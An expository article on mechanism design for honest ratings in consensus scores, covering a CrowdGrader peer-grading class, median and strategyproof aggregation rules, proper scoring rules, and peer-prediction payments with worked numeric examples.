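# Incentives for honest ratings when reviews are combined into a consensus score

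## Why people who rate things may not rate honestly

A consensus score is a single value computed from many people's ratings of the same item, such as the stars beside a product, the share of positive reviews under a video game, or the mark a piece of homework gets when classmates grade it. Shoppers, teachers and hiring committees rely on these scores because no one person can examine everything. But raters usually gain little from rating carefully, and some gain from rating falsely. Economists and computer scientists treat this as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which a person's best choice depends on what others choose. They look for ways to combine ratings or reward raters that make careful, honest rating worthwhile.

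### A class that stopped grading

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class at a US university in which dishonest grading became a serious problem. The class had 83 students and 27 homework assignments. For each assignment, every student graded five classmates' submissions using a web tool called CrowdGrader. The tool combined the grades into a consensus grade for each submission, and part of each student's own mark depended on how close their grades came to the consensus.

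The first assignments were easy, and many submissions deserved full marks. As the course went on, more and more students gave the maximum to every submission they graded. By the 13th assignment, about 60 percent of them were doing this, and work with obvious flaws received high grades.

Careful graders lost marks under these conditions. *CrowdGrader* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2013), which sets out the tool's design, describes a common setting in which 75 percent of a student's mark comes from their own submission and 25 percent from their grading. On a ten-point scale, the grading part is $1-\sqrt{v/32}$, where $v$ is the average squared gap between the student's grades and the consensus. Suppose a student accurately grades five submissions as 10, 10, 8, 7 and 6, but the consensus is 10 for all five. The gaps are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4, so $v$ is 5.8 and the grading part is 0.57, which earns the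 student 1.4 of the 2.5 available points. A classmate who gives all five a 10 without opening them earns the full 2.5. A proper review of programming homework took between five and ten minutes per submission, so the careful student works for up to fifty minutes and ends up about a point worse off. Students who had started out honest noticed this and began grading like the others.

Before the 14th assignment, the instructor announced a new procedure that would penalize blanket top marks. The share of students giving them dropped sharply. But the instructor had designed the procedure in a hurry and it did not work, so the students went back to giving blanket top marks. Two years earlier, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky had written that the incentive "worked well in practice", citing the number of reviews that students completed, but a student could complete a review by giving all tens.

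CrowdGrader's developers then let instructors and teaching assistants grade some submissions themselves, and scored students' grading against those grades where they existed. De Alfaro and colleagues report figures from the first half of 2015 for classes with at least 50 students. In 93 assignments before the change, 24.3 percent of students gave top marks to everything they graded. In the 31 later assignments where instructors used the option, 11.3 percent did. Of the remaining top grades that instructors checked, 62.7 percent were within 5 percent of the instructor's grade and 73.3 percent were within 10 percent.

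The paper concludes from this that unjustified top-marking "effectively ceased", which seems too strong, because more than a quarter of the top grades were still off by over 10 percent. The before-and-after comparison also had no control group. Instructors who took up the option may have differed from those who did not, and the "before" figure includes the class just described, whose 27 assignments may account for more than a quarter of the 93. Still, the fall is large, and it fits how that class reacted when it expected a penalty.

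Peer grading doesn't usually go this wrong. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, analyzed 288 CrowdGrader assignments, but could compare consensus and instructor grades only for the 19 in which instructors had graded at least 30 percent of the submissions. In those, the two grades had a correlation of 0.81 and differed by an average of about 6 points out of 100. Students in those classes may have graded more carefully because they expected a check.

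### Not looking, and wanting to move the score

The problem in the class was mostly a lack of effort. The students wanted to finish and to stop losing points for disagreeing. They had no particular wish to see a flawed program get full marks, since CrowdGrader never gives students their own work to grade, and giving a stranger's submission a ten doesn't raise the grade on their own.

A hotel owner who posts a one-star review of the hotel across the street may know that hotel very well, but wants its score to fall. Jurca and Faltings, in *Truthful Opinions from the Crowds*, cite press reports of such fake ratings on Amazon, on TripAdvisor and in song charts, and expect more of them as people realize what a better score is worth.

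*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) makes a similar distinction between "underprovision" and "honesty". Underprovision arises because forming an opinion takes time and the benefit goes to other people. Honesty problems come from conflicts of interest, but also from milder motives: raters may want to be nice, fear retaliation, or care what others will think of them. The fear of retaliation has some basis in CrowdGrader, where students rate the reviews they receive. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky found that a grade more than 20 percent below the consensus drew a tit-for-tat low rating about 38 percent of the time. By default those ratings make up 10 percent of the grader's mark, so students who grade harshly can lower their own marks.

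The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may not work on the other. A modest reward for accuracy should work on a student who doesn't care where the score ends up, provided it covers the trouble of looking, but the hotel owner will ignore it if a lower score for the rival is worth more. A formula that ignores extreme ratings can reduce the effect of the owner's one star, but it doesn't help in a class where most of the grades are tens, because there the honest six is the extreme rating.

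### The people who never rate

Many people have an opinion but don't submit a rating, and this distorts a score even when every rating in it is honest. In *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, Guo, Kong and Liu (2025) give an example in which half of all customers would rate an item 1 and half would rate it 2, so the true average is 1.5. Every unhappy customer submits a rating, but a happy customer does so only with probability $q$. The observed average then tends to $(1+2q)/(1+q)$. If a quarter of the happy customers submit ratings, that is 1.2, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not bring it closer to 1.5.

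The share of people who stay silent varies widely. Miller and colleagues mention that eBay buyers and sellers left feedback on more than half of the transactions in one large sample, although a purely selfish user would not have bothered. On Steam, a large store for PC games, most customers never wrote a review before October 2019, when the store's software began asking players for one. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the number of new reviews per day then rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000. The prompt appeared after about three hours of play. There were 4.25 times as many reviews just above that mark as just below it, and the share of positive ones was 6.6 percentage points higher, which suggests that the silent players had been more satisfied than those who reviewed without being asked.

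Asking players for reviews also made a game's rating label less responsive. Chen and colleagues tested how often a label with fixed boundaries, like the ones Steam displays, would respond when a game's early reviews turned worse. Above the three-hour mark, the share of downturns the label responded to fell from 42 percent to 12 percent; below it, the share fell from 47 percent to 41 percent. Prompted players reacted less to changes in a game than volunteers did, and a score already near its ceiling moves less for any given change in opinion.

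### Signals and equilibria

A blender's true quality, which the consensus score is meant to reveal, is whether it is well made or badly made. A buyer's signal is their own experience with it. In an example with numbers from Miller and colleagues, 85 percent of people who buy a good blender have a good experience, as do 45 percent of those who buy a bad one. An honest rating reports the buyer's signal after whatever effort the system asks for. It can still be wrong about the blender's quality, because 15 percent of people who buy a good one will honestly rate it badly. The consensus score depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the ratings. Grades of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 6 give a consensus of 9.2 if the rule is the average and 10 if it is the median.

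A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per person, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Write $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for what rater $i$ gets from strategy $s_i$ when the others play $s_{-i}$. The strategies $s^*$ form an equilibrium if, for every rater $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

Everyone giving tens was such an equilibrium in the CrowdGrader class, because a student who alone began to grade honestly lost about a point in the example above. It was also an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the reports contain no information about quality. Careful grading by everyone can also be an equilibrium under the same rules. If the consensus is 10, 10, 8, 7 and 6, a student who gives five tens loses about a point too, and will grade carefully if the point is worth more to them than the time it takes.

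Raters earn higher rewards in the uninformative equilibrium, where everyone reports the same thing regardless of what they see, than they do by rating honestly. Jurca and Faltings explain that these identical reports agree perfectly, whereas honest raters see slightly different things and so never agree completely. Students in the uninformative equilibrium get higher marks for their grading and do less work.

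A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, so the inequality has to hold for every possible $s_{-i}$. If an instructor graded every submission and scored students only on how close they came to the instructor's grades, careful grading would be dominant for any student who thought the marks worth the effort, because what classmates did would not affect that student's score. Jurca and Faltings rank the guarantees a designer can hope for against raters who collude. The strongest is honesty as a dominant strategy, followed by honesty as the only equilibrium, and then honesty as one of several equilibria, where any stable agreement to lie leaves at least one of the liars worse off.

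### Paying for an honest forecast

The incentive problem has a clean solution when someone forecasts the probability of an event and everybody later sees whether it happened. The solution, which several rating schemes borrow from, is to pay the forecaster using a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn at least as much by stating their real belief as by stating anything else, and strictly proper if they expect to earn more. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for any forecast and so gives no incentive to be honest.

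The best-known strictly proper rule is the logarithmic rule, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that the next buyer of the blender will be satisfied. The table shows the average payment this forecaster can expect from stating different probabilities, under the logarithmic rule and under a linear rule, which pays the stated probability itself.

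| Stated probability | Logarithmic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 (real belief) | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | 0.70 |

The linear rule looks reasonable but rewards exaggerating as far as possible. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Under the logarithmic rule, someone who says 0.99 gains a little if the buyer is satisfied and loses 4.6 if not, and a 30 percent chance of that loss outweighs the gain. More generally, with belief $b$ and statement $p$, the expected payment is $b\ln p+(1-b)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope, $b/p-(1-b)/(1-p)$, is positive when $p$ is below $b$, zero at $p=b$ and negative above it, so the expected payment is highest when the statement matches the belief. The payments in the table are all negative, but adding a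 fixed fee or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the incentive, and a large enough multiplier can make it worthwhile for a forecaster to gather information.

Proper scoring rules came out of weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" and proposed one based on squared error. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the general definition in 1956.

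### Items with an answer, and matters of taste

A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a rating often can't be checked this way, and Miller and colleagues list several reasons. There may be no objective outcome, or only the owners may know it, as with how often a blender breaks down. The outcome may also depend on the rating itself, as when a member of an admissions committee can in effect veto a candidate and so make a negative verdict come true. Or the outcome may arrive too late to motivate raters.

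Some items have an answer that a second person can check. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) calls such tasks verifiable and divides them into those where a rating is either right or wrong, such as labeling a message as spam, and those where it can only be nearer to or farther from the correct answer, such as grading an essay.

Two viewers can disagree about whether a film is good without either being mistaken, and there may be no true quality for the score to approach. A viewer can still be dishonest by reporting a reaction they did not have, but it may not make sense to call a rating accurate or inaccurate. A professional critic's verdict is also an opinion, and a scheme that penalizes viewers for disagreeing with it would teach them to imitate the critic.

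Researchers have proposed four main answers. The first is to combine ratings by a rule such as the median, so that raters can't pull the score closer to where they want it by exaggerating, though this gives them no reason to examine the items more carefully. The second, peer prediction, pays raters based on how their reports relate to those of other raters, so it needs no outside check and can be used even for matters of taste. The third is to have someone trustworthy evaluate a few items, then reward or penalize raters based on how their ratings of those items compare. The fourth is to give more weight to raters with a good record, which requires some way to tell a good record from a habit of agreeing with everyone else.

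## The case for combining ratings by the median or a related rule

The simplest remedy for false ratings is to change the formula that combines them. If raters have already formed their opinions, and the only worry is that they will exaggerate to pull the score their way, it is enough to use a formula under which exaggerating can't help them. The system then needs no payments, trusted evaluations or records of past ratings. It also works for matters of taste, because nobody has to decide which rating is correct.

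### Exaggerating under an average

In *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, LeGrand and Cytron illustrate the problem with the 1983 film *Videodrome*, which had five ratings on Metacritic, a website that collects critics' reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings were 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.88, with an average of 0.716. If each critic wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own rating, the critic at 0.88 finds 0.716 too low and can raise the average to 0.74 by voting 1.

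The best vote for any critic follows from the arithmetic. Let $r_i$ be the score critic $i$ wants and $v_i$ the vote they cast, with $n$ critics in all. The average equals $r_i$ when $v_i$ is $n r_i$ minus the sum of everyone else's votes. If that number falls off the scale, the nearest end of the scale is the best the critic can do:

$$v_i=\min\Big(\max\Big(n r_i-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j,\;0\Big),\;1\Big).$$

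If the others vote honestly, the critic at 0.88 would need a vote of 4.4 − 2.7 = 1.7 to bring the average to 0.88, so the best vote is the maximum, 1. The critic at 0.40 has more room to exaggerate. If the other four vote honestly, a vote of 0 lowers the average to 0.636.

The other critics can make the same calculation. If all five keep adjusting until nobody wants to change, they reach a Nash equilibrium with votes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and an average of 0.70. The critic who wants 0.70 has that score. The critic who wants 0.40 would like the average to be lower but is already voting 0, and the other three would like it to be higher but are already voting 1.

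LeGrand and Cytron prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that if there are several, they all have the same average. In equilibrium, everyone who wants a higher average votes 1 and everyone who wants a lower one votes 0. The average is therefore at least the share of raters who want it higher, and at most the share who want it at least as high as it is. Neither share can grow as the average rises, so only one average can satisfy both limits.

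When everyone exaggerates, the outcome is 0.70, close to the honest average of 0.716. But some people will rate honestly, and they lose influence to those who exaggerate. The best exaggeration also depends on knowing the other votes, which favors people who vote late on a site that displays the running score. Individual votes become nearly useless to readers too, since someone who sees a 1 learns only that the critic wanted a score above 0.70.

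### Why the median resists exaggeration

The median of the five ratings is 0.80, and it stays there if the critic at 0.88 votes 1. More generally, suppose an odd number of raters each want the score as close as possible to their own value. A rater whose value is the median already has the score they want. A rater whose value is below the median wants a lower score, but voting anywhere below the median leaves it unchanged, because the number of votes on each side stays the same. Voting above the median either leaves it unchanged or raises it further from the rater's value. The same reasoning applies in reverse to raters above the median. None of this depends on how the others vote, so honesty is a dominant strategy and the median is a strategyproof rule.

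With an even number of raters, the usual practice of averaging the two middle ratings can give raters a reason to misreport. If the honest ratings are 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88, the consensus score is 0.75, but the critic whose honest rating is 0.70 can bring it to exactly 0.70 by voting 0.60. Always taking the lower of the two middle ratings removes this incentive.

The median is also less sensitive to extreme ratings than the average. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 visitors to an English fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median, but a single guess of a million would have made the average far too high. The median also works for letter grades,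 because it requires only that ratings can be ranked from low to high. An average of star ratings makes sense only if the step from one star to two means as much as the step from four to five.

Dietrich and List also prove that the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that raters judge independently and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. They call these assumptions "very unrealistic", because people share evidence and can all be misled by it. If raters are merely more likely to be reliable than to be misled, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off short of certainty.

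### Adding fixed points

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes a family of strategyproof rules, of which the median is the best known. To build such a rule, a designer picks some numbers in advance, adds them to the ratings and takes the median of the whole list. The added numbers act as extra ratings that never change, so the argument for the plain median still holds.

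The surprising half of Moulin's theorem is the converse. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, give a version for rules that treat all raters alike and never jump when a rating changes slightly. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if there are $n+1$ fixed points $\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n$ on the scale such that, for all ratings $r_1,\dots,r_n$,

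$$\text{score}=\operatorname{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n).$$

Designers usually also want the rule to be efficient, meaning that no other score would suit some rater better without suiting another worse. Efficiency requires one fixed point at each end of the scale. These two cancel out, leaving $n-1$ fixed points. Together with the $n$ ratings, they make a list of $2n-1$ numbers, which is always odd, so there is a single middle number even when the number of raters is even.

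The theorem rules out many plausible compromises, including the trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. It gives *Videodrome* about 0.77, and the critic whose honest rating is 0.70 can bring that to exactly 0.70 by voting 0.50. Restricting raters to whole stars doesn't help either. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, including a five-star scale.

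For the five critics, suppose the fixed points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Sorted together, the fixed points and the critics' ratings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.88, and the middle number is 0.70. That is also the average the critics reached when they all exaggerated, and LeGrand and Cytron prove that this median and that average always match if the fixed points are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. A site can therefore run the same rule by collecting honest ratings, having software exaggerate on behalf of each rater until no change would help anyone, and publishing the resulting average. A rater gains nothing by exaggerating as well, because the software has already done it for them.

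The software can also vote outside the scale. If it can vote anywhere from −99 to 100, the five votes become −99, −99, 2, 100 and 100, and their average is 0.80, the ordinary median. Two fixed points now lie below 0 and two above 1, so they cancel out. By changing how far outside the scale the software can vote, a designer can get rules between the one with evenly spaced points and the ordinary median.

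LeGrand and Cytron searched a family of such rules for the one that came closest to the plain average on 4,581 films with at least three critics' ratings on Metacritic in April 2008. They minimized the root-mean-square gap between the rule's score and each film's average, weighting each film by its number of ratings. The search varied two parameters. The first, $a$, is 1 divided by the width of the interval in which the software can vote, so 1 gives the evenly spaced rule and values near 0 give a rule close to a median. The second, $b$, sets the balance between low and high scores, with 0.5 treating them symmetrically. The best fit was $a=0.3647$ and $b=0.4820$, which lets the software vote between about −0.84 and 1.90. The gap at those values was 0.032, or about three points on Metacritic's 100-point scale.

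That seems a small drawback for removing the incentive to exaggerate, though it is only a typical figure. For *Videodrome*, these parameters put the fixed points at −0.29, 0.26, 0.81 and 1.35 and give a score of 0.80, which is 0.084 above the average. The fit also measures closeness to the average, not to the films' quality. LeGrand and Cytron had to assume the critics' published ratings were honest, since they knew of no large set of ratings collected under a strategyproof rule. They also warn that the best parameters may be very different for other kinds of ratings.

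### The ignored minority

LeGrand and Cytron themselves raise the serious objection that the median can ignore almost half of the raters. If five people rate an item 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0, just as it would be if the two who liked it had not voted. They call this "majority tyranny" and think the average, 0.4, is a much better consensus. Freeman and colleagues make the same point about public budgets. If 100 residents want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, a median gives everything to the first project.

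Defenders of strategyproof rules can answer by moving the fixed points. With points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ratings 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 produce a score of 0.4, the same as the average. When every vote is 0 or 1, the rule with evenly spaced points returns the share of 1s, a property called proportionality. Freeman and colleagues prove that among rules that treat raters alike and never jump, this is the only one that is both strategyproof and proportional. When some raters vote 0 and the rest vote 1, the median of the ratings and fixed points together always lands on a fixed point, and proportionality determines where that point must be. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021), which studies where to put a shared facility such as a library, derives the same rule without assuming equal treatment, requiring only that the rule be strategyproof and proportional and return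 the shared rating when all raters agree.

The evenly spaced rule also limits how far the score can differ from the average. If the score is $s$, at most a share $s$ of the raters can be above it. The average is highest when those raters all give 1 and everyone else gives $s$, which makes it $s+s(1-s)$. The gap is $s(1-s)$, which is never more than a quarter of the scale, and the same limit applies when the average is below the score. The plain median can differ from the average by almost half the scale. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) proves that no strategyproof rule has a smaller worst-case gap than the evenly spaced one.

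The drawback of the evenly spaced rule is that it can give too low a score when ratings bunch near the top, as they often do online. Five ratings of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 have an average and a median of 0.9. The rule adds 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to the list and takes the median, which lowers the score to 0.8, the lowest rating anyone gave. Such bunching is probably why the best fit to the Metacritic data was closer to the median than to the evenly spaced rule.

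The median also wastes information when raters are honest. If their errors follow a bell curve, the median of a large group needs about 57 percent more ratings than the average to be equally precise. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015), which studies networks that collect readings from self-interested participants, calls this kind of loss "the price of robustness". In a simulation with 10,000 random samples, averaging the reports that participants would send under a median rule gave a smaller error than taking their median. The paper suggests that an operator could announce a median and secretly use an average, as long as participants can't discover the real rule by experimenting. Raters on a public site could easily discover it that way.

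A better reply is that the median isn't the most precise strategyproof rule. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) compares rules by how well they estimate the average opinion of the population the raters come from. When opinions are spread symmetrically, some strategyproof rules have a smaller mean squared error than the median. It also identifies the rules with the best worst-case performance on a bounded scale, and these beat the median too.

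### Several scores at once

Many sites publish more than one score for an item, such as separate scores for a hotel's cleanliness and its location. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved that when an outcome has more than one dimension, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person's preferences determine the outcome. The theorem assumes that raters may have any continuous and convex preferences, including those in which the score a rater wants on one dimension depends on the score on another. For example, a guest who thinks the location score is too generous might want a lower cleanliness score to compensate.

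The obvious way to extend the median to two dimensions is to choose the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's ratings, but this rule can reward dishonest ratings. Suppose four raters want the pairs (0.4, 0), (0.4, 1), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). If they all report honestly, the result is (0.5, 0.5). If the last rater reports (0.4, 1) instead, the result is (0.4, 1), which is much closer to what that rater wants.

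LeGrand and Cytron point out that a site can use a separate strategyproof rule for each score if the cleanliness score each rater wants doesn't depend on the location score, and vice versa. Their argument is convincing when readers look at the scores separately, but less so when the site combines them into an overall score, because raters may then care mainly about the total.

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) applies a related idea to academic conferences. Reviewers score each paper on criteria such as novelty and experiments, then make an overall recommendation, but they disagree about how much each criterion should count. The method learns one mapping from criteria scores to recommendations by minimizing the total distance from the reviewers' own recommendations. Within a large family of distance measures, only the sum of absolute differences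 meets three conditions: it follows unanimous recommendations, it never ranks a paper below one with worse recommendations, and it is strategyproof. When every reviewer reads every paper and they agree on the criteria scores, using this measure gives each paper its median recommendation.

The proof covers only that special case, whereas real reviewers read a few papers each. The researchers also tried the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. The papers it selected overlapped 79.2 percent with those the conference accepted. They consider the change "arguably for the better", but without an independent measure of the papers' quality, the overlap shows only that the method would have changed which papers were accepted.

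Rankings cause a similar problem even when each item has one score. Suppose three people rate film A at 8, 6 and 1, and film B at 7, 3 and 9. The medians are 6 and 7, so B ranks first. The first person prefers A and can put it first by lowering their rating of B from 7 to 5, which reduces B's median to 5. The median protects a single item's score from manipulation by raters who care about that score, but many people who rate products or films may care more about which one ranks higher.

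### Questions with linked answers

The answers to several questions sometimes constrain one another. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
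| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Even when each expert's estimates are consistent, the group's medians may not be. Here, the median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem, since the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of total output is 3,016 billion.

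Dietrich and List prove that whenever three or more questions constrain one another as in the table, no rule that resists manipulation can also accept every consistent set of answers, always return a consistent result, treat all raters alike and stay neutral between two competing sets of answers. They show that a rule can resist manipulation only if it settles each question from the answers to that question alone. Otherwise an expert could shift the GDP figure by misreporting something else. But a rule that settles each question separately can produce inconsistent results.

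One solution is to use the median only for the basic quantities and calculate the rest. In the example, the group would multiply the median output per worker by the median number of workers to get a GDP of 2,756 billion. The result is always consistent, and nobody can manipulate the two basic estimates. But experts can still manipulate the GDP estimate. Expert 1, who believes GDP is 2,900 billion, could report 27 million workers instead of 25 million. The median number of workers would then rise to 27 million and GDP to 2,862 billion, which is closer to what this expert believes.

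The median also stays consistent when raters differ only in how generous they are, meaning that for any two raters, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. One rater is then in the middle on every question, and the median matches all of that rater's answers. Strict and lenient graders may roughly fit this pattern, but the three experts don't, because Expert 2 has the lowest estimate of output per worker and the highest estimate of the number of workers.

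Freeman and colleagues found a third way around the impossibility theorem, for budgets in which the projects' shares must add up to 100 percent. Separate medians usually don't add up, so their method moves the fixed points upward until the medians total 100 percent. They prove that misreporting can't bring the budget closer to the one a resident wants, measured by the sum of the gaps across all projects. This doesn't contradict the theorem because Dietrich and List use a stricter test. They count it as manipulation if someone can move any one answer toward their own view, whatever happens to the other answers. Freeman and colleagues allow this as long as the other answers move away from that person's view by at least as much in total. Their method therefore suits residents who care about the whole budget, but it doesn't stop a resident who cares about only one project from misreporting. With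 three or more projects, no proportional rule of this type is efficient, so there can be another budget that some residents would prefer and none would like less.

These theorems show that opportunities to manipulate exist, but raters may not take them. Dietrich and List note that whether raters do so depends on how much they know about other people's judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome.

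### What raters want, and whether they look

Under a strategyproof rule, raters do best by reporting the consensus score they want, which is an honest rating only if they want the consensus to match their own experience, as most film critics may. A hotel owner who wants a rival across the street to score badly still does best under the median by giving it one star. Defenders can reply that the median limits the damage, since a single false rating can shift it only as far as a neighboring rating, although enough false ratings can move any median.

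The rule also does not address the lack of effort in the CrowdGrader class, since all the theorems above assume that raters already know what they think. In a large crowd, one careful rating hardly changes the score under any formula, so even people who want the score to be right have little reason to rate carefully.

LeGrand and Cytron don't model effort. They come closest to addressing it in a footnote, where they hope that most critics care more about their professional reputations than about a film's Metacritic score. Reputation can motivate a critic who signs their reviews, but it does little to motivate an anonymous customer. The median does save raters the work of studying other votes before choosing their own.

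A designer could keep the median and pay raters separately for effort, for instance by comparing their reports with one another. But raters would then care about the payment as well as the score. The median's guarantee covers only the score, so the payment would need to reward honesty too.

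## The case for paying raters by how well they predict one another

To pay raters for careful work, we need something to compare their ratings with. If nobody can check the item itself, the only comparison available is other raters' reports. The simplest scheme pays raters for agreeing with each other, as CrowdGrader did. Peer prediction instead pays each rater according to how well their report helps predict another rater's.

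### Paying for agreement

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces payment for agreement to a 2004 computer game in which two randomly matched players label the same picture and score if their labels match. The game was a cheap way to label pictures, but players do best by guessing what most people would say. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

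Paying for agreement on ratings hides bad experiences in the same way. Miller and colleagues describe an eBay seller with an excellent record. Suppose 90 percent of such sellers are reliable and satisfy 98 percent of their buyers, while the rest satisfy 80 percent. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect this seller, but still puts the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied at 89 percent. If the site pays a dollar for matching the next rating, an honest complaint earns 11 cents on average and false praise earns 89 cents.

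One way to correct this is to pay more for agreement on the less expected answer. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, use the example of a client who hires a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90 percent of their clients, bad ones satisfy 15 percent, and the client initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this plumber is good. The review site compares the client's report with one other client's and pays $1.54 if both say "good", $2.62 if both say "bad", and nothing if they differ. After good work, the client thinks there is an 87 percent chance that another client would be satisfied, so an honest report earns $1.34 on average and a lie earns $0.34. After bad work, an honest report earns $1.60 on average and a lie earns $0.60. In both cases, the client expects to earn $1 more by being honest, as long as the other client is honest too.

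### Scoring the forecast behind a rating

Miller and colleagues' method is a general way to find such payments. The system starts with how common each type of product is and how often each type gives buyers a good experience. In the blender example, half of all blenders are good, and good blenders satisfy 85 percent of buyers while bad ones satisfy 45 percent. Each rater reports only "good" or "bad". The system picks a second rater, the reference rater, and uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability that the reference rater had a good experience. It then pays the first rater by applying a strictly proper scoring rule to that probability and the reference rater's actual report.

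With no reports, the probability of a good experience is 0.65. After one report, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{bad report})=\frac{0.5\times0.15\times0.85+0.5\times0.55\times0.45}{0.35}\approx0.54,$$

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{good report})=\frac{0.5\times0.85\times0.85+0.5\times0.45\times0.45}{0.65}\approx0.71.$$

The table shows what the first rater earns under the logarithmic rule.

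| Rater's report | Reference rater says "good" | Reference rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A rater who had a bad experience believes there is a 54 percent chance that the reference rater had a good one. Reporting "bad" therefore earns about −0.69 on average, and reporting "good" earns about −0.75. If the system paid raters only for agreeing, this rater would do better to report "good". After a good experience, reporting "good" earns about −0.60 on average, and reporting "bad" earns about −0.67.

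In effect, raters choose whether the system scores them on a forecast of 0.71 or 0.54, and a proper scoring rule makes it best to choose the one they believe. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium whenever different experiences lead to different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues prove that they do, except by coincidence. Raters don't have to do the calculations themselves, but they have to trust the system to do them correctly.

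A site with a long history can estimate the numbers it needs from past ratings. For example, Miller and colleagues sort products into nine types, which satisfy 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of buyers. With the starting frequencies they assume for these types, one good rating raises the predicted chance of satisfying the next buyer from 50 to 59 percent.

The method also works when ratings arrive one at a time, with each rater scored against the next. But the last rater has no reason to be honest because nobody follows them, which makes the second-to-last rater's payment unreliable, and the problem carries back to the first rater. Miller and colleagues solve this by grouping the last three raters, scoring them against each other in a circle, and publishing their reports only after all three have submitted.

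### When raters know something the system doesn't

The payments above reliably reward honesty only if raters and the system start from the same probabilities. Suppose buyers know that this brand makes good blenders 80 percent of the time, but the system still assumes 50 percent. A buyer with a bad experience then thinks there is a 0.66 probability that the next buyer will be satisfied. Saying "good" has the higher expected payment when a buyer puts that probability above about 0.63, so this buyer can expect to earn more by lying.

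Raters can also know something about each other. On a grant panel, an economist with some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal may be able to forecast their ratings better than the system can. The economist may then misreport to bring the system's forecast closer to the economist's own. Miller and colleagues suggest asking panelists to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view, so that they can report what they know about other disciplines' views directly. They also suggest letting raters report their starting beliefs, preferably before they see the item, because they may unconsciously adjust those beliefs after seeing it.

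### What it costs to make people look

The method can reward effort as well as honesty. Miller and colleagues prove that the payments can always be scaled up enough to make examining the item worthwhile for a rater, provided the other raters examine it too. Larger payments can also outweigh an outside reason to lie, such as a bribe, if the system can afford to pay more than the rater would gain by lying.

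The multiplier may have to be large. A rater who never tries the blender does best to report "good" and expects a score of −0.656. A rater who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.632, which is 0.024 more. If trying the blender properly takes a dollar's worth of time, the multiplier has to be about 42 to make up for it. A rater's payment can then vary by up to $38, depending on how another rater's blender performed. If raters also get a fixed fee, set so that nobody ever owes money, the average payment is about $26.

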